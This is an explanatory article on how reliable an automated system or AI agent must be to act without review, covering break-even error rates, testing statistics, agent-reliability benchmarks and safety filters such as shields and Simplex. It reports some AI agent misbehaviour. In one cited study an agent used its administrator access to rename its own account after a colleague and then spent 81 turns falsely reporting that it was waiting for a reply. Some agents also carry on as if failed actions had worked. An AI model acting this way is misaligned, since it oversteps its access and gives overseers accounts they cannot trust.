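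Defenders of grading can point out that the military procedure begins with hazards rather than broken parts. Engineers must also analyse requirements at indices 1 to 3, and the lander's error was probably in its requirements. The car industry has added a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm caused by the limits of a function that is working as intended. Arnold Engineering Development Complex tells analysts to address the risk of the hazard, not of the failure, and to consider STPA for software and control systems. These measures are sensible, but none of them depends on a failure rate, so defenders who cite them accept much of Leveson's point. STPA doesn't specify how much effort a function deserves, however, so an organisation with a hundred functions and a limited budget still needs some kind of grade.

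Machine learning makes the objection harder to answer. Engineers can call the lander's requirements incomplete because somebody wrote them down. A learned function gets its behaviour more from data than from a specification, as ISO/IEC points out, and there may be no prior specification to test it against. If a dosing model gives a harmful dose to a patient unlike any in its training data, engineers may not be able to say that it departed from its design, so they must define failure before they can count the model's failures.

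## How reliable must a system be to act alone, and can tests show it?

Once engineers have defined what counts as an error, they have to decide how many errors are too many. That depends on how much harm an error does and how much effort it would take to catch one. Comparing the two gives an error rate below which a system may as well act alone. When an error would do serious harm, that rate is so low that testing for it becomes a large project.

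### When a review pays for itself

Suppose an online shop has a program that approves refunds. Each decision is wrong with probability $p$, and each error that nobody corrects costs the shop $L$ dollars. If the program acts alone, the shop loses $pL$ per decision on average. The shop could instead pay a reviewer $c$ dollars to check each decision before any money moves. The reviewer misses a share $m$ of the errors, so the average cost becomes $c + mpL$. Acting alone is cheaper when $pL < c + mpL$, which rearranges to

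$$p < \frac{c}{(1-m)L}.$$

If a review costs 2 dollars and misses 30% of errors, and a wrong refund costs 50 dollars, the break-even error rate is $2/(0.7 \times 50)$, or 5.7%, about one refund in 18. Below that rate, review costs more than it saves. If the same program pays suppliers, and a wrong payment costs 50,000 dollars, the break-even rate drops to 0.0057%, or one error in 17,500 payments.

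A worse reviewer raises the threshold. If the reviewer misses 90% of errors, the supplier program may act alone at up to one error in 2,500, because a review that poor isn't worth 2 dollars. The payments are no safer, and the shop should probably look for a better reviewer.

The formula also assumes that a caught error costs nothing to correct. If correcting one costs $r$ dollars, $L - r$ replaces $L$, and the threshold rises a little. The cost of delay should be included in $c$. With an insulin pump in the middle of the night, the harm may occur before anyone could read a request for review. Review is then impossible, and the choice is between the program and some other way of doing the job.

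### Leaving the task to people

A person doing the job is the obvious alternative, and people cost money and make mistakes too. Say a person costs 10 dollars more per decision than the program and is wrong once in a thousand decisions. The average cost is then $10 + 0.001L$. This beats the reviewed program when

$$p > \frac{10 - c + 0.001L}{mL}.$$

With the same reviewer as before, the cheapest arrangement depends on the program's error rate as follows.

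| Loss per error | Program alone | Program with review | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dollars | below 5.7% | 5.7% to 54% | above 54% |
| 50,000 dollars | below 0.0057% | 0.0057% to 0.39% | above 0.39% |

A program can be as good as a human, the standard people often propose for letting a machine act alone, and still need review. In the second row, a program that matches the person's error rate of 0.1% costs 50 dollars per decision on its own, against 60 for the person, so it is good enough to replace the person. But with a review it costs 17 dollars. Its error rate would have to be nearly twenty times lower to justify dropping the review.

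### Where averages mislead

Expected loss is a good guide for someone who can make the same bet many times and pay for the bad outcomes out of the good ones. Suppose a company has a million dollars, and each action its program takes has a one-in-a-million chance of an error that costs the whole million. The expected loss is 1 dollar per action and a review costs 2 dollars, so by this rule the company should skip the review. But over a million actions, the chance of at least one such error is 63%, and a single one would bankrupt the company. Reviewing every action would reduce that chance to 26%. An owner might reasonably pay for the reviews even though they lose money on average.

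Whoever applies the rule also decides which harm to count in $L$. If a wrong decision does 50,000 dollars of harm to a customer and the company expects to pay only 500 of it, the company's own break-even rate is 0.57%, a hundred times the rate that counts all the harm. Courts and regulators can close that gap by making the company pay in full, but a question of fairness remains. A company that saves 2 dollars on each of 25,000 decisions and causes one 50,000-dollar injury has broken even, but the injured person has not and may never have agreed to take part.

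One remedy is to limit the probability of the worst outcomes separately from the average. Engineers do this when they derive an integrity level from how often they will tolerate a burst tank. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes something similar for AI agents in banks. Each deployed agent would have a standard record of evidence with pass-or-fail "floors". If an agent failed a safety floor, the bank could not issue the record, however well the agent did on average.

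### Acting only on the clear cases

So far $p$ has been the same for every decision, but most systems make more errors on some kinds of cases than others. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) showed when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a smudged character instead of guessing. The machine should guess only if the probability that its best guess for that character is wrong falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. This is the origin of the *reject option*, now also known as abstaining or selective prediction. In the refund shop, rejecting a case means sending it to the reviewer, and the threshold is the break-even rate applied to each case.

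Suppose each of a program's errors costs 5,000 dollars, which puts the break-even error rate at 0.057%. The program is wrong 1% of the time overall, far too often to act alone on every case. But suppose 90% of its cases are easy, with an error rate of 0.01%, and the rest are hard, with an error rate of nearly 10%. The program could then handle the easy 90% unsupervised and send the hard cases to a reviewer. This would cost about 15.50 dollars per case on average, compared with 17 dollars if the reviewer sees everything and 50 dollars if the program decides everything.

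All of this depends on the program correctly identifying which cases are hard. If it gives wrong answers with high confidence, those cases end up in the easy pile, which nobody checks. Suppose the program makes one error on 10,000 easy cases. If ten hard cases are misfiled among them and it gets just one of those wrong, the pile's error rate roughly doubles. Whoever deploys the program therefore has to measure the error rate on the cases it accepts, which is supposed to be tiny.

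### What error-free trials prove

Suppose a program makes no errors in $n$ trials. Its error rate could still be above zero. A program with error rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent trials without a mistake with probability $(1-p)^n$. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability is just 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

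By the statistical *rule of three*, a hundred trials without an error show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%.

Setting $3/n$ equal to the break-even rate gives the number of error-free trials that would justify acting alone:

$$n = \frac{3(1-m)L}{c}.$$

The 50-dollar refunds need about 53 trials, which is an afternoon's work, and the 50,000-dollar payments need 52,500. The number of trials is proportional to the possible loss, so if the shop can cap the loss on any one action at 500 dollars, the payments need only 525. When errors could be expensive, such a cap is often the easiest way to get permission for a system to run unattended, provided that the cap holds.

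A good program can also fail this test by bad luck. A program whose true error rate is a third of the break-even rate gets through 52,500 trials without an error only 37% of the time, and one whose rate is a tenth of break-even does so 74% of the time. A program that makes one error can still pass, but it needs more trials. The upper bound after one error is about $4.7/n$, so the shop would need some 83,000 trials in all.

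Errors also count only if someone notices them. If the only check on each trial is the reviewer who misses 30% of errors, a clean record of $n$ trials bounds the error rate at $3/(0.7n)$, and the number of trials required rises from 52,500 to 75,000. Checking them at 2 dollars each costs 150,000 dollars. Since dropping the review saves at most 2 dollars per payment, the testing pays for itself only after at least 75,000 unattended payments. A shop that already reviews every payment can collect the same evidence from those reviews, which is a good reason to start with reviews and keep the records.

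### What the trials have to be like

Above all, the trials have to resemble use. If the shop tests its program on January's returns, the result is weak evidence of how it will do in December, when half the parcels are gifts. Fraudsters make this worse because they look for cases the tests left out. Hsu and colleagues want testers to include hard cases, tool failures, conflicting instructions and hostile text hidden in outside documents. Such tests are good for finding faults, but they aren't a random sample of ordinary work, so applying the rule of three to them doesn't give the error rate in use. A careful deployer needs both these tests and a random sample of ordinary work, and shouldn't combine their error counts.

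The program also has to stay the same. Hsu and colleagues define the thing under test as a deployment, meaning a particular model version with its tools, credentials, surrounding software and operating environment. A change in any of these can void the evidence or require partial retesting. Under a strict reading, a model update after 50,000 clean trials resets the count to zero. Outsiders can't easily tell which updates to a neural network are small, which helps justify the reset even though it seems harsh for a small fix. If a supplier releases a new model every two months, its customers have two months both to run their 52,500 trials and to benefit from them.

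The trials also have to be independent. Software errors cluster, because one faulty rule affects every case it applies to. If a program mishandles a certain invoice format, 52,500 payments to twenty suppliers that use other formats will not reveal the error. For that kind of error, the number of independent trials is closer to twenty.

Clustered errors can also defeat the 500-dollar cap. The 525-trial figure assumes that each loss occurs independently. If the program repeats one mistake across a hundred accounts before anyone notices, the loss is again 50,000 dollars, and the shop needs the longer test. So the cap has to cover the total the program can lose between an error and its discovery. Christiano's bound for low-stakes settings likewise multiplies the damage per decision by the delay before correction.

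### Rates too low to test

The top integrity level includes rates as low as one dangerous failure in a billion hours, which is impractical to show by testing. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 342 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also addressed a common proposal for avoiding the problem, which was to write several versions of a program separately and combine their outputs by vote. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and did so independently, joint failures would be extremely rare, and testers could confirm each version's failure rate in a reasonable time. But engineers would also have to show that the versions fail independently.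 Butler and Finelli pointed out that testing for this at such low rates would take impossibly long, just as testing the whole system would.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They found that if a program has run for $t$ hours without failing, somebody with no other information should give it an even chance of running another $t$ hours without failing. To believe in a failure rate of one in a billion hours, an engineer must therefore have been nearly convinced of it before the test began. They considered possible grounds for such a conviction, including mathematical proof, careful development and experience with similar products, and found that these help but fall well short.

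Driving is a milder case, since people crash fairly often. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven when Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation wrote *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, twelve and a half years. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

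Testers can count reported crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are so much more frequent that, by Kalra and Paddock's figures, about 1.6 million miles without one would be enough to show that a system matches human drivers. This works only to the extent that minor crashes predict fatal ones. There are decades of data on that relationship for human drivers, but a machine may fail differently. It could avoid minor crashes very well and still drive at full speed into the side of a lorry.

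Testers cannot confirm beforehand that such systems meet the required failure rate, so the case for letting one act alone has to rest partly on something other than tests. This does not show that the systems are unsafe. Passenger jets depend on software that nobody could have tested to the required rate, and they crash very rarely. Limiting what a system can do helps because it reduces how much anyone has to prove.

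### Errors over many steps

AI agents are a long way from one error in a billion hours, partly because they work in many steps. If each step succeeds with probability $s$, independently of the others, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $s^n$. An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time. To finish it correctly 99% of the time, the agent would have to get 99.99% of steps right.

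The steps of a real task aren't independent. An agent that notices a mistake can go back and fix it, which makes long tasks easier than the formula suggests, but an agent that doesn't notice may base all its later steps on the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

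To find out where such failures begin, they studied 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. The original error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record, such as a search result, contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

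All 95 runs were failures, so the study can describe how runs fail but not how often agents recover from mistakes. Runs in which an agent recovered would mostly have ended in success and been left out of the sample. The annotator was also an AI model, Claude, which rated its confidence as high for only 38 runs. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the 95 runs, which allows a rough check. Claude placed the origin of the failure before that point in 37 of them. This is plausible because the two labels mean slightly different things, but it leaves the word "early" open to dispute.

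### The same task, run again

A customer who asks for the same refund on two different days should get the same answer. Researchers measure this consistency by running an agent on the same task several times. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass^k is $p^k$ (*Beyond pass@1*, 2026). Pass@k suits a programmer who can run tests on ten drafts and discard nine. For an agent that acts on the world, pass^k is usually the measure that matters, because actions such as wire transfers can't be discarded.

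*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of this kind. It tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was the 165-task validation set of GAIA, a collection of research tasks that involve web browsing and files. The second was τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service, limited to the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of grading errors. Each model tried each task five times under identical conditions. The team also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail a fifth of the time, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were.

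They score consistency separately from success. If an agent succeeds on a share $\hat p$ of its attempts at a task, its consistency score for that task is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Constant failure gets full marks because it is predictable. If an agent always fails at the same tasks, its owner can find out which ones and keep it away from them.

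Across 24 months of releases, they found that accuracy rose substantially while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. All the models had low outcome consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was phrased differently. This makes it less likely that trials resemble use, since customers don't phrase requests the way test sets do. The newest models broke the rules of the customer-service job much less often. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

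The safety result is the hardest to use when deciding whether a system may act alone. Twenty-six tasks run five times make 130 trials per model. By the rule of three, even a model with no serious violations could have a true rate of up to about 2.3%, and because the five runs of a task aren't independent, a more appropriate bound is nearer 11%. An AI model also judged which actions were violations. The severity scale gives a high-severity violation four times the weight of a low-severity one, whereas the wrong supplier payment cost a thousand times as much as the wrong refund. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because averages hide rare disasters.

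Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a newer and larger study, *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They built 507 tasks from the daily work of shops, hotels, car insurers, a bank's IT desk and a consulting firm, and gave each model 20 attempts at each task. A program then checked the company's records, and an attempt passed only if every required change was there and nothing else had changed.

| Model | Succeeds on one attempt | Succeeds on all 20 (estimated) |
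|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times running about 0.03% of the time. The real figure is over a thousand times higher because its failures are concentrated in certain tasks. It seems to handle almost half the tasks dependably and to fail repeatedly at most of the others. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average success rate, but Astra is much more consistent. Astra's owner could plausibly learn which jobs to give it, while Kimi-K3's owner could not rely on it for most of the jobs it sometimes gets right. Opus 5 and Astra look more consistent than Rabanser and colleagues' results would suggest, though the tasks are different. Consistency also means that when Astra gets a type of job wrong,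 it is likely to get it wrong for every customer.

Not every failed attempt is an error under the break-even rule. An agent that gives up on a refund wastes some staff time, while one that refunds the wrong customer loses money. Li and colleagues sorted the failures by their main feature. In 2% of Claude Opus 5's failures, the agent succeeded in changing the records but made the wrong change. That is 0.67% of all attempts, or one in 150. At that rate, it could easily be reliable enough to issue 50-dollar refunds alone, but its error rate would be over a hundred times too high for 50,000-dollar payments. The true error rate may be higher than 0.67%, because another 96% of its failures involved trouble with tools, and that category includes agents that carried on as if a failed action had worked.

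### Do agents know when to stop?

An agent with a 0.67% error rate could still take on high-stakes work if it used Chow's reject option well, which requires telling its good attempts from its bad ones. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish two skills. *Calibration* means that when an agent claims 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* means that it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that says "80%" about everything and is right 80% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence can't show which cases to reject. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

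Asking for a number after the fact is also easier than stopping in the middle of a job. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical tasks where they must sometimes go ahead, sometimes take a different route and sometimes stop. On the tasks that called for a different route, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right in all three attempts at a task. The best agent, GPT-5.6-luna, did so on 11% of these tasks. Some agents did better on tasks that called for stopping, and GPT-6 Astra was steady there. GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the weaker agents, had a perfect record on 31% of the tasks that called for going ahead, but it didn't get any "different route" task right even once. There were few "different route" tasks (18 for GLM), so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the pattern fits a system that has learned to finish tasks.

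### Half the time and four-fifths of the time

The best-known measure of AI agents is the *time horizon*, which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates for a chosen success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, researchers run the model about eight times on each task and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. They can then read off the horizon at 80% or any other rate.

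The choice of rate makes a great difference. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The fitted curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/t_{50})^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $t_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off. These two horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58. If the same curve held all the way up, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds.

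The seven-second figure should not be taken literally. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours. The same calculation puts the 99% horizon at nearly ten minutes. But the longest tasks in METR's original set were also 16 hours, so the true 50% horizon may be longer. If it were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the 99% horizon would be two minutes. A higher 50% horizon would therefore lower the 99% horizon, which suggests that the curve is being extrapolated too far.

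Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, objects that METR's 50% bar doesn't address reliable performance and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. He is right that an estimate based on 50% success can't justify letting a system act alone, but METR never offered it for that purpose. The measure is still useful for comparing models, though it has become imprecise for the most capable ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

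Naam thinks that the 80% figures are also far too high for real work. He uses success rates that OpenAI and Google have published for tasks their own staff gave to AI models. He puts the 80% horizon at around nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and somebody who knows the particular code may be up to ten times faster. This explains only part of the gaps between Naam's figures and METR's, which are over thirtyfold. The rest presumably comes from real tasks being messier than test tasks.

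METR's tasks are also more forgiving than error-critical work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself says very few of them are "punishing". A model that makes a mistake can usually try something else and still get full marks. A model controlling a pump can't undo a wrong dose, so a model's horizon on error-critical tasks could be shorter than either of METR's figures.

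## How does limiting a system's actions limit harm?

Besides testing how often a system chooses wrongly, developers can restrict the actions it chooses from. If every action the system can take is tolerable in every state it can reach, its safety doesn't depend on choosing well. This holds whether the choices come from a neural network, a random process or an attacker who has broken into the computer.

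Hospitals rely on this argument when they let patients control their own pain relief. After major surgery, a patient can press a button for more morphine. An overdose can kill, and engineers can't verify how a patient will behave, as Sha points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The pump therefore has to be safe whatever the patient does with the button.

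For the argument to hold, somebody has to show that:

- the system has no way to act except through the permitted actions, and cannot alter whatever enforces them;
- each permitted action is tolerable in each state that can occur;
- each permitted action leaves at least one tolerable action for the next step;
- the real world behaves as the proof assumes.

Whether an action is tolerable often depends on the state, but the simplest limits ignore it. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with its weapons armed, which is unsafe in a depot but acceptable when the vehicle is engaging a target.

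### Fixed limits

The simplest limit is to give a system no write access. Its actions then never change the state of the world, so nobody has to analyse sequences of actions, although its reports can still do harm.

A short list of permitted actions rules out every change that those actions cannot make. Sha's example is a fast sorting program that nobody has been able to verify. The program can access the list only through a small verified component, which lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. The worst it can do is return the right items in the wrong order or take too long. Another program can check the order of a thousand items with 999 comparisons. If the check fails or a timer runs out, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, using up to about 500,000 comparisons. The result is always correct, whatever the unverified program does.

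Caps restrict the size of an action. If a controller requests a value $u$ and the limits are $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$, the machine receives

$$\max(u_{\min}, \min(u_{\max}, u)).$$

If an online shop's program can pay suppliers up to 500 dollars at a time and make 20 payments an hour, the shop could lose 80,000 dollars in the eight hours that staff take to notice a mistake. A limit of two payments an hour reduces the worst case to 8,000 dollars, and a limit of 2,000 dollars in total per day reduces it to 2,000 dollars. Of these limits, only the daily total keeps that day's loss from growing further if staff take longer to notice.

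Restricting a system's operating conditions limits the states it can encounter rather than the actions it can take. A drone that must stay over an empty field can't fall on a crowd, and driverless taxis confined to mapped districts encounter fewer kinds of junction. The restriction works only if something detects that the system is about to leave its permitted conditions and there is a safe fallback. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) lists departure from the design envelope as a trigger for handing control to a person, but treats the handover itself as a hazard. At the Arkansas Nuclear One plant in 2010, operators did not properly complete a transfer of a control rod from automatic to manual control, and the reactor's power rose too high within about 40 seconds.

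Delaying an action gives people time to stop it. If staff would notice nine in ten wrong payments within a day, holding each payment for a day prevents nine-tenths of the losses, though every supplier gets paid a day late. Delay doesn't help where waiting does harm, as with an aircraft or an insulin pump. Designers can also delay only the dangerous step. The Department of Defense advises crews to load and energise an unmanned vehicle's weapons as late as possible, so that mistakes are harmless for more of the mission.

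Being able to undo an action makes it tolerable because its effect can be temporary. However, undoing it must remain possible until somebody needs to do so. If a program may overwrite files and also delete the backups, nobody can count on undoing its mistakes.

### Finding the safe states

A fixed cap on a system's actions has to be safe in the worst state. When a patient's blood sugar is already low, no dose of insulin is safe, so a fixed cap on an insulin pump would have to be zero and the pump could never deliver any. A useful limit therefore has to change with the state. A *filter* applies such a limit by checking each proposed action against the current state before the machine carries it out.

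Checking that the next state is acceptable isn't enough. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but it is going to. They therefore distinguish the allowed set, which contains every state that breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the controller can go on obeying the rules. If the car is $d$ metres from the wall, moves at $v$ metres per second and can brake at $b$ metres per second squared, it needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop, so it is safe when

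$$v^2 \le 2bd.$$

With good brakes on a dry road ($b = 8$), the top safe speed is about 28 metres per second, or 100 kilometres per hour, if the car has 50 metres to stop. If it has two feet, the top safe speed is about 3 metres per second, a jogging pace.

Few systems have such a convenient formula, but the safe set can be found by elimination. Let $A$ be the allowed set, and let $f(x, a, e)$ be the next state if the system takes action $a$ in state $x$ while the environment does $e$. Start with $W_0 = A$. In each round, delete every state in which no action is sure to keep the system inside what is left:

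$$W_{k+1} = \{x \in W_k : \text{some } a \text{ gives } f(x,a,e) \in W_k \text{ for every possible } e\}.$$

If there are finitely many states, the deletions eventually stop. The remaining set $W$ is the largest set from which some action always keeps the system inside, and control engineers call it the *viability kernel*. In state $x$, the filter permits exactly the actions

$$\{a : f(x,a,e) \in W \text{ for every possible } e\}.$$

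A system that starts in $W$ has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads back into $W$. The system therefore always stays in $W$, which contains no forbidden states, however badly it chooses among permitted actions. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes the same idea as a game, in which a state is safe if the controller has a strategy that works whatever the environment does.

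### A shield for a water tank

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and error, using rewards. The errors are a problem if the program controls real equipment, and rewarding good behaviour doesn't guarantee that the finished program behaves well. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues put a filter, which they call a *shield*, between the learner and its environment.

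The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The program opens and closes an inflow valve and has to learn how to save energy. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whatever the program does. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To protect the valve from wear, the program must also leave it in each new position for at least three seconds.

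The three-second rule forces the shield to look ahead. If the program opens the valve at 93 litres and nobody draws any water, the level could reach $93 + 3 \times 2 = 99$ litres before the valve may close. Opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. Closing the valve at 4 litres could bring the level down to $4 - 3 \times 1 = 1$ litre. Closing it at 3 litres could empty the tank, so an open valve must stay open until the level reaches 4. Alshiekh and colleagues give these two limits, and the rest follow from the same arithmetic, in whole litres, once the valve is free to move.

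| Valve now | Level | What the shield permits | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | Open only | Another second closed could empty the tank |
| Closed | 2 to 93 | Either | |
| Closed | 94 to 99 | Stay closed | Opening could add 6 litres |
| Open | 1 to 3 | Stay open | Closing could drain 3 litres |
| Open | 4 to 97 | Either | |
| Open | 98 to 99 | Close only | Another second open could add 2 litres |

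By design, the program remains free to choose over most of the range. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield removes an action only if taking it would let the environment, acting within the model, force a violation. They call this *minimum interference*. The shield contains no information about energy use and doesn't need any, because even a wasteful choice is safe between 4 and 93 litres.

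The full game has 602 states, probably 100 water levels times six valve conditions (open or closed, for one, two or at least three seconds), plus two special states. One special state means the program has broken a rule. The other means the tank has behaved in a way the model doesn't allow, which counts as a win for the shield. So if scale in the valve has worn away and 3 litres now flow in per second, opening it at 93 litres could make the tank overflow without contradicting the proof.

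They also tested shields on robots in small grid worlds, a simulated car and the video game *Seaquest*. A crude model was enough for the car's shield, whose only input was which walls were within 60 pixels of the car. The car moved 3 pixels and could turn 7.5 degrees per step, so it needed roughly 23 pixels to turn through a right angle, well under the 60 that the shield covered. With the shield, the car never crashed and learned faster, while without it the car was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the shield enforced its rules about surfacing for oxygen without changing the score. All of these were simulations with simple rules, and in the grid worlds the model was exact, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well shields work when the model is wrong.

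A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. With replacement, the learner may never learn that its choice was unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest penalizing the original choice, but the trained program may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. A perfect record with the shield on doesn't show that the program is safe without it, because the shield may have replaced unsafe choices.

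Building a shield has since become easier. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model of a grid world automatically and computes the shield once, before training. One test environment has a slippery floor beside lava, so the tool calculates the probability of ever falling in and lets the user set a threshold for it. Generating the model automatically requires an environment that is a program whose rules a computer can read, so it would not work for a hospital ward.

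### A simple controller that takes over

For an aircraft, finding the whole safe set may take far too much computation. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha proposed an approach that needs less computation, called the *Simplex architecture*. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify, with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller normally runs the machine. If its next command might take the machine outside the region from which the simple controller can recover, the simple controller takes over. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the result as combining the safety of the simple controller with the features of the complex one.

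Suppose $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command that the complex controller wants, $u_{\text{b}}$ is the backup's command, and $C_S$ is the set of states from which the backup keeps the machine safe. In the notation of *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), slightly simplified, the machine receives

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in } C_S, \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

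In the car example, suppose the backup is full braking and there is a check every tenth of a second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 27.5 metres from the wall and the complex controller commands it to hold its speed, it will be 25.5 metres away at the next check, so the command goes through. At that check, holding speed would leave only 23.5 metres, so the brakes come on and the car stops half a metre short of the wall.

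The check only had to determine whether the machine could still recover after holding speed, not whether holding speed was a good idea. Sha stresses this point because engineers can often judge recoverability even when they can't tell whether a complex controller's command is correct. The filter can simulate the backup from the predicted next state and see whether it reaches somewhere the machine can stay indefinitely, such as a standstill or, for a fixed-wing aircraft, a safe holding circle. This avoids the need for a map of all the safe states, but it recognises fewer states as safe than the full elimination would. For example, if the backup can only brake, the filter rejects some states from which swerving would have worked.

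Switching abruptly to full brakes is also unpleasant for passengers and hard on machinery. Hobbs and colleagues describe a gentler kind of filter that picks the safe command closest to the one the controller issued, so the car slows gradually as it nears the wall.

Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example of Simplex in practice. Its normal flight software was new and sophisticated, while its secondary software was based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle. He says engineers must verify that faults in the complex part of such a design can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have agreed to consider.

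Aviation engineers now call this family of techniques *runtime assurance*. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the ordinary way. Under the standard, a verified monitor and one or more simple recovery functions keep such a function within bounds. The Department of Defense cites F3269 as one way to implement a "deterministic checkpoint", a predictable point at which a person or program can stop unpredictable behaviour.

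In the best-known case, the unverified controller was a human. In May 2016, a student pilot turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity lost consciousness over Arizona. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system predicts the path that this one manoeuvre would take and starts the manoeuvre when that path, with a safety margin included, would hit the terrain.

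Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's designers ranked preventing collisions last, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a part it depends on has failed. To decide how late it should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers settled on activating with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

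Simplex normally requires a backup that engineers have proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system runs. The backup proposes a complete path to safety, and a monitor checks it. If a new path fails, the machine follows the last path that passed, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. In simulations, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

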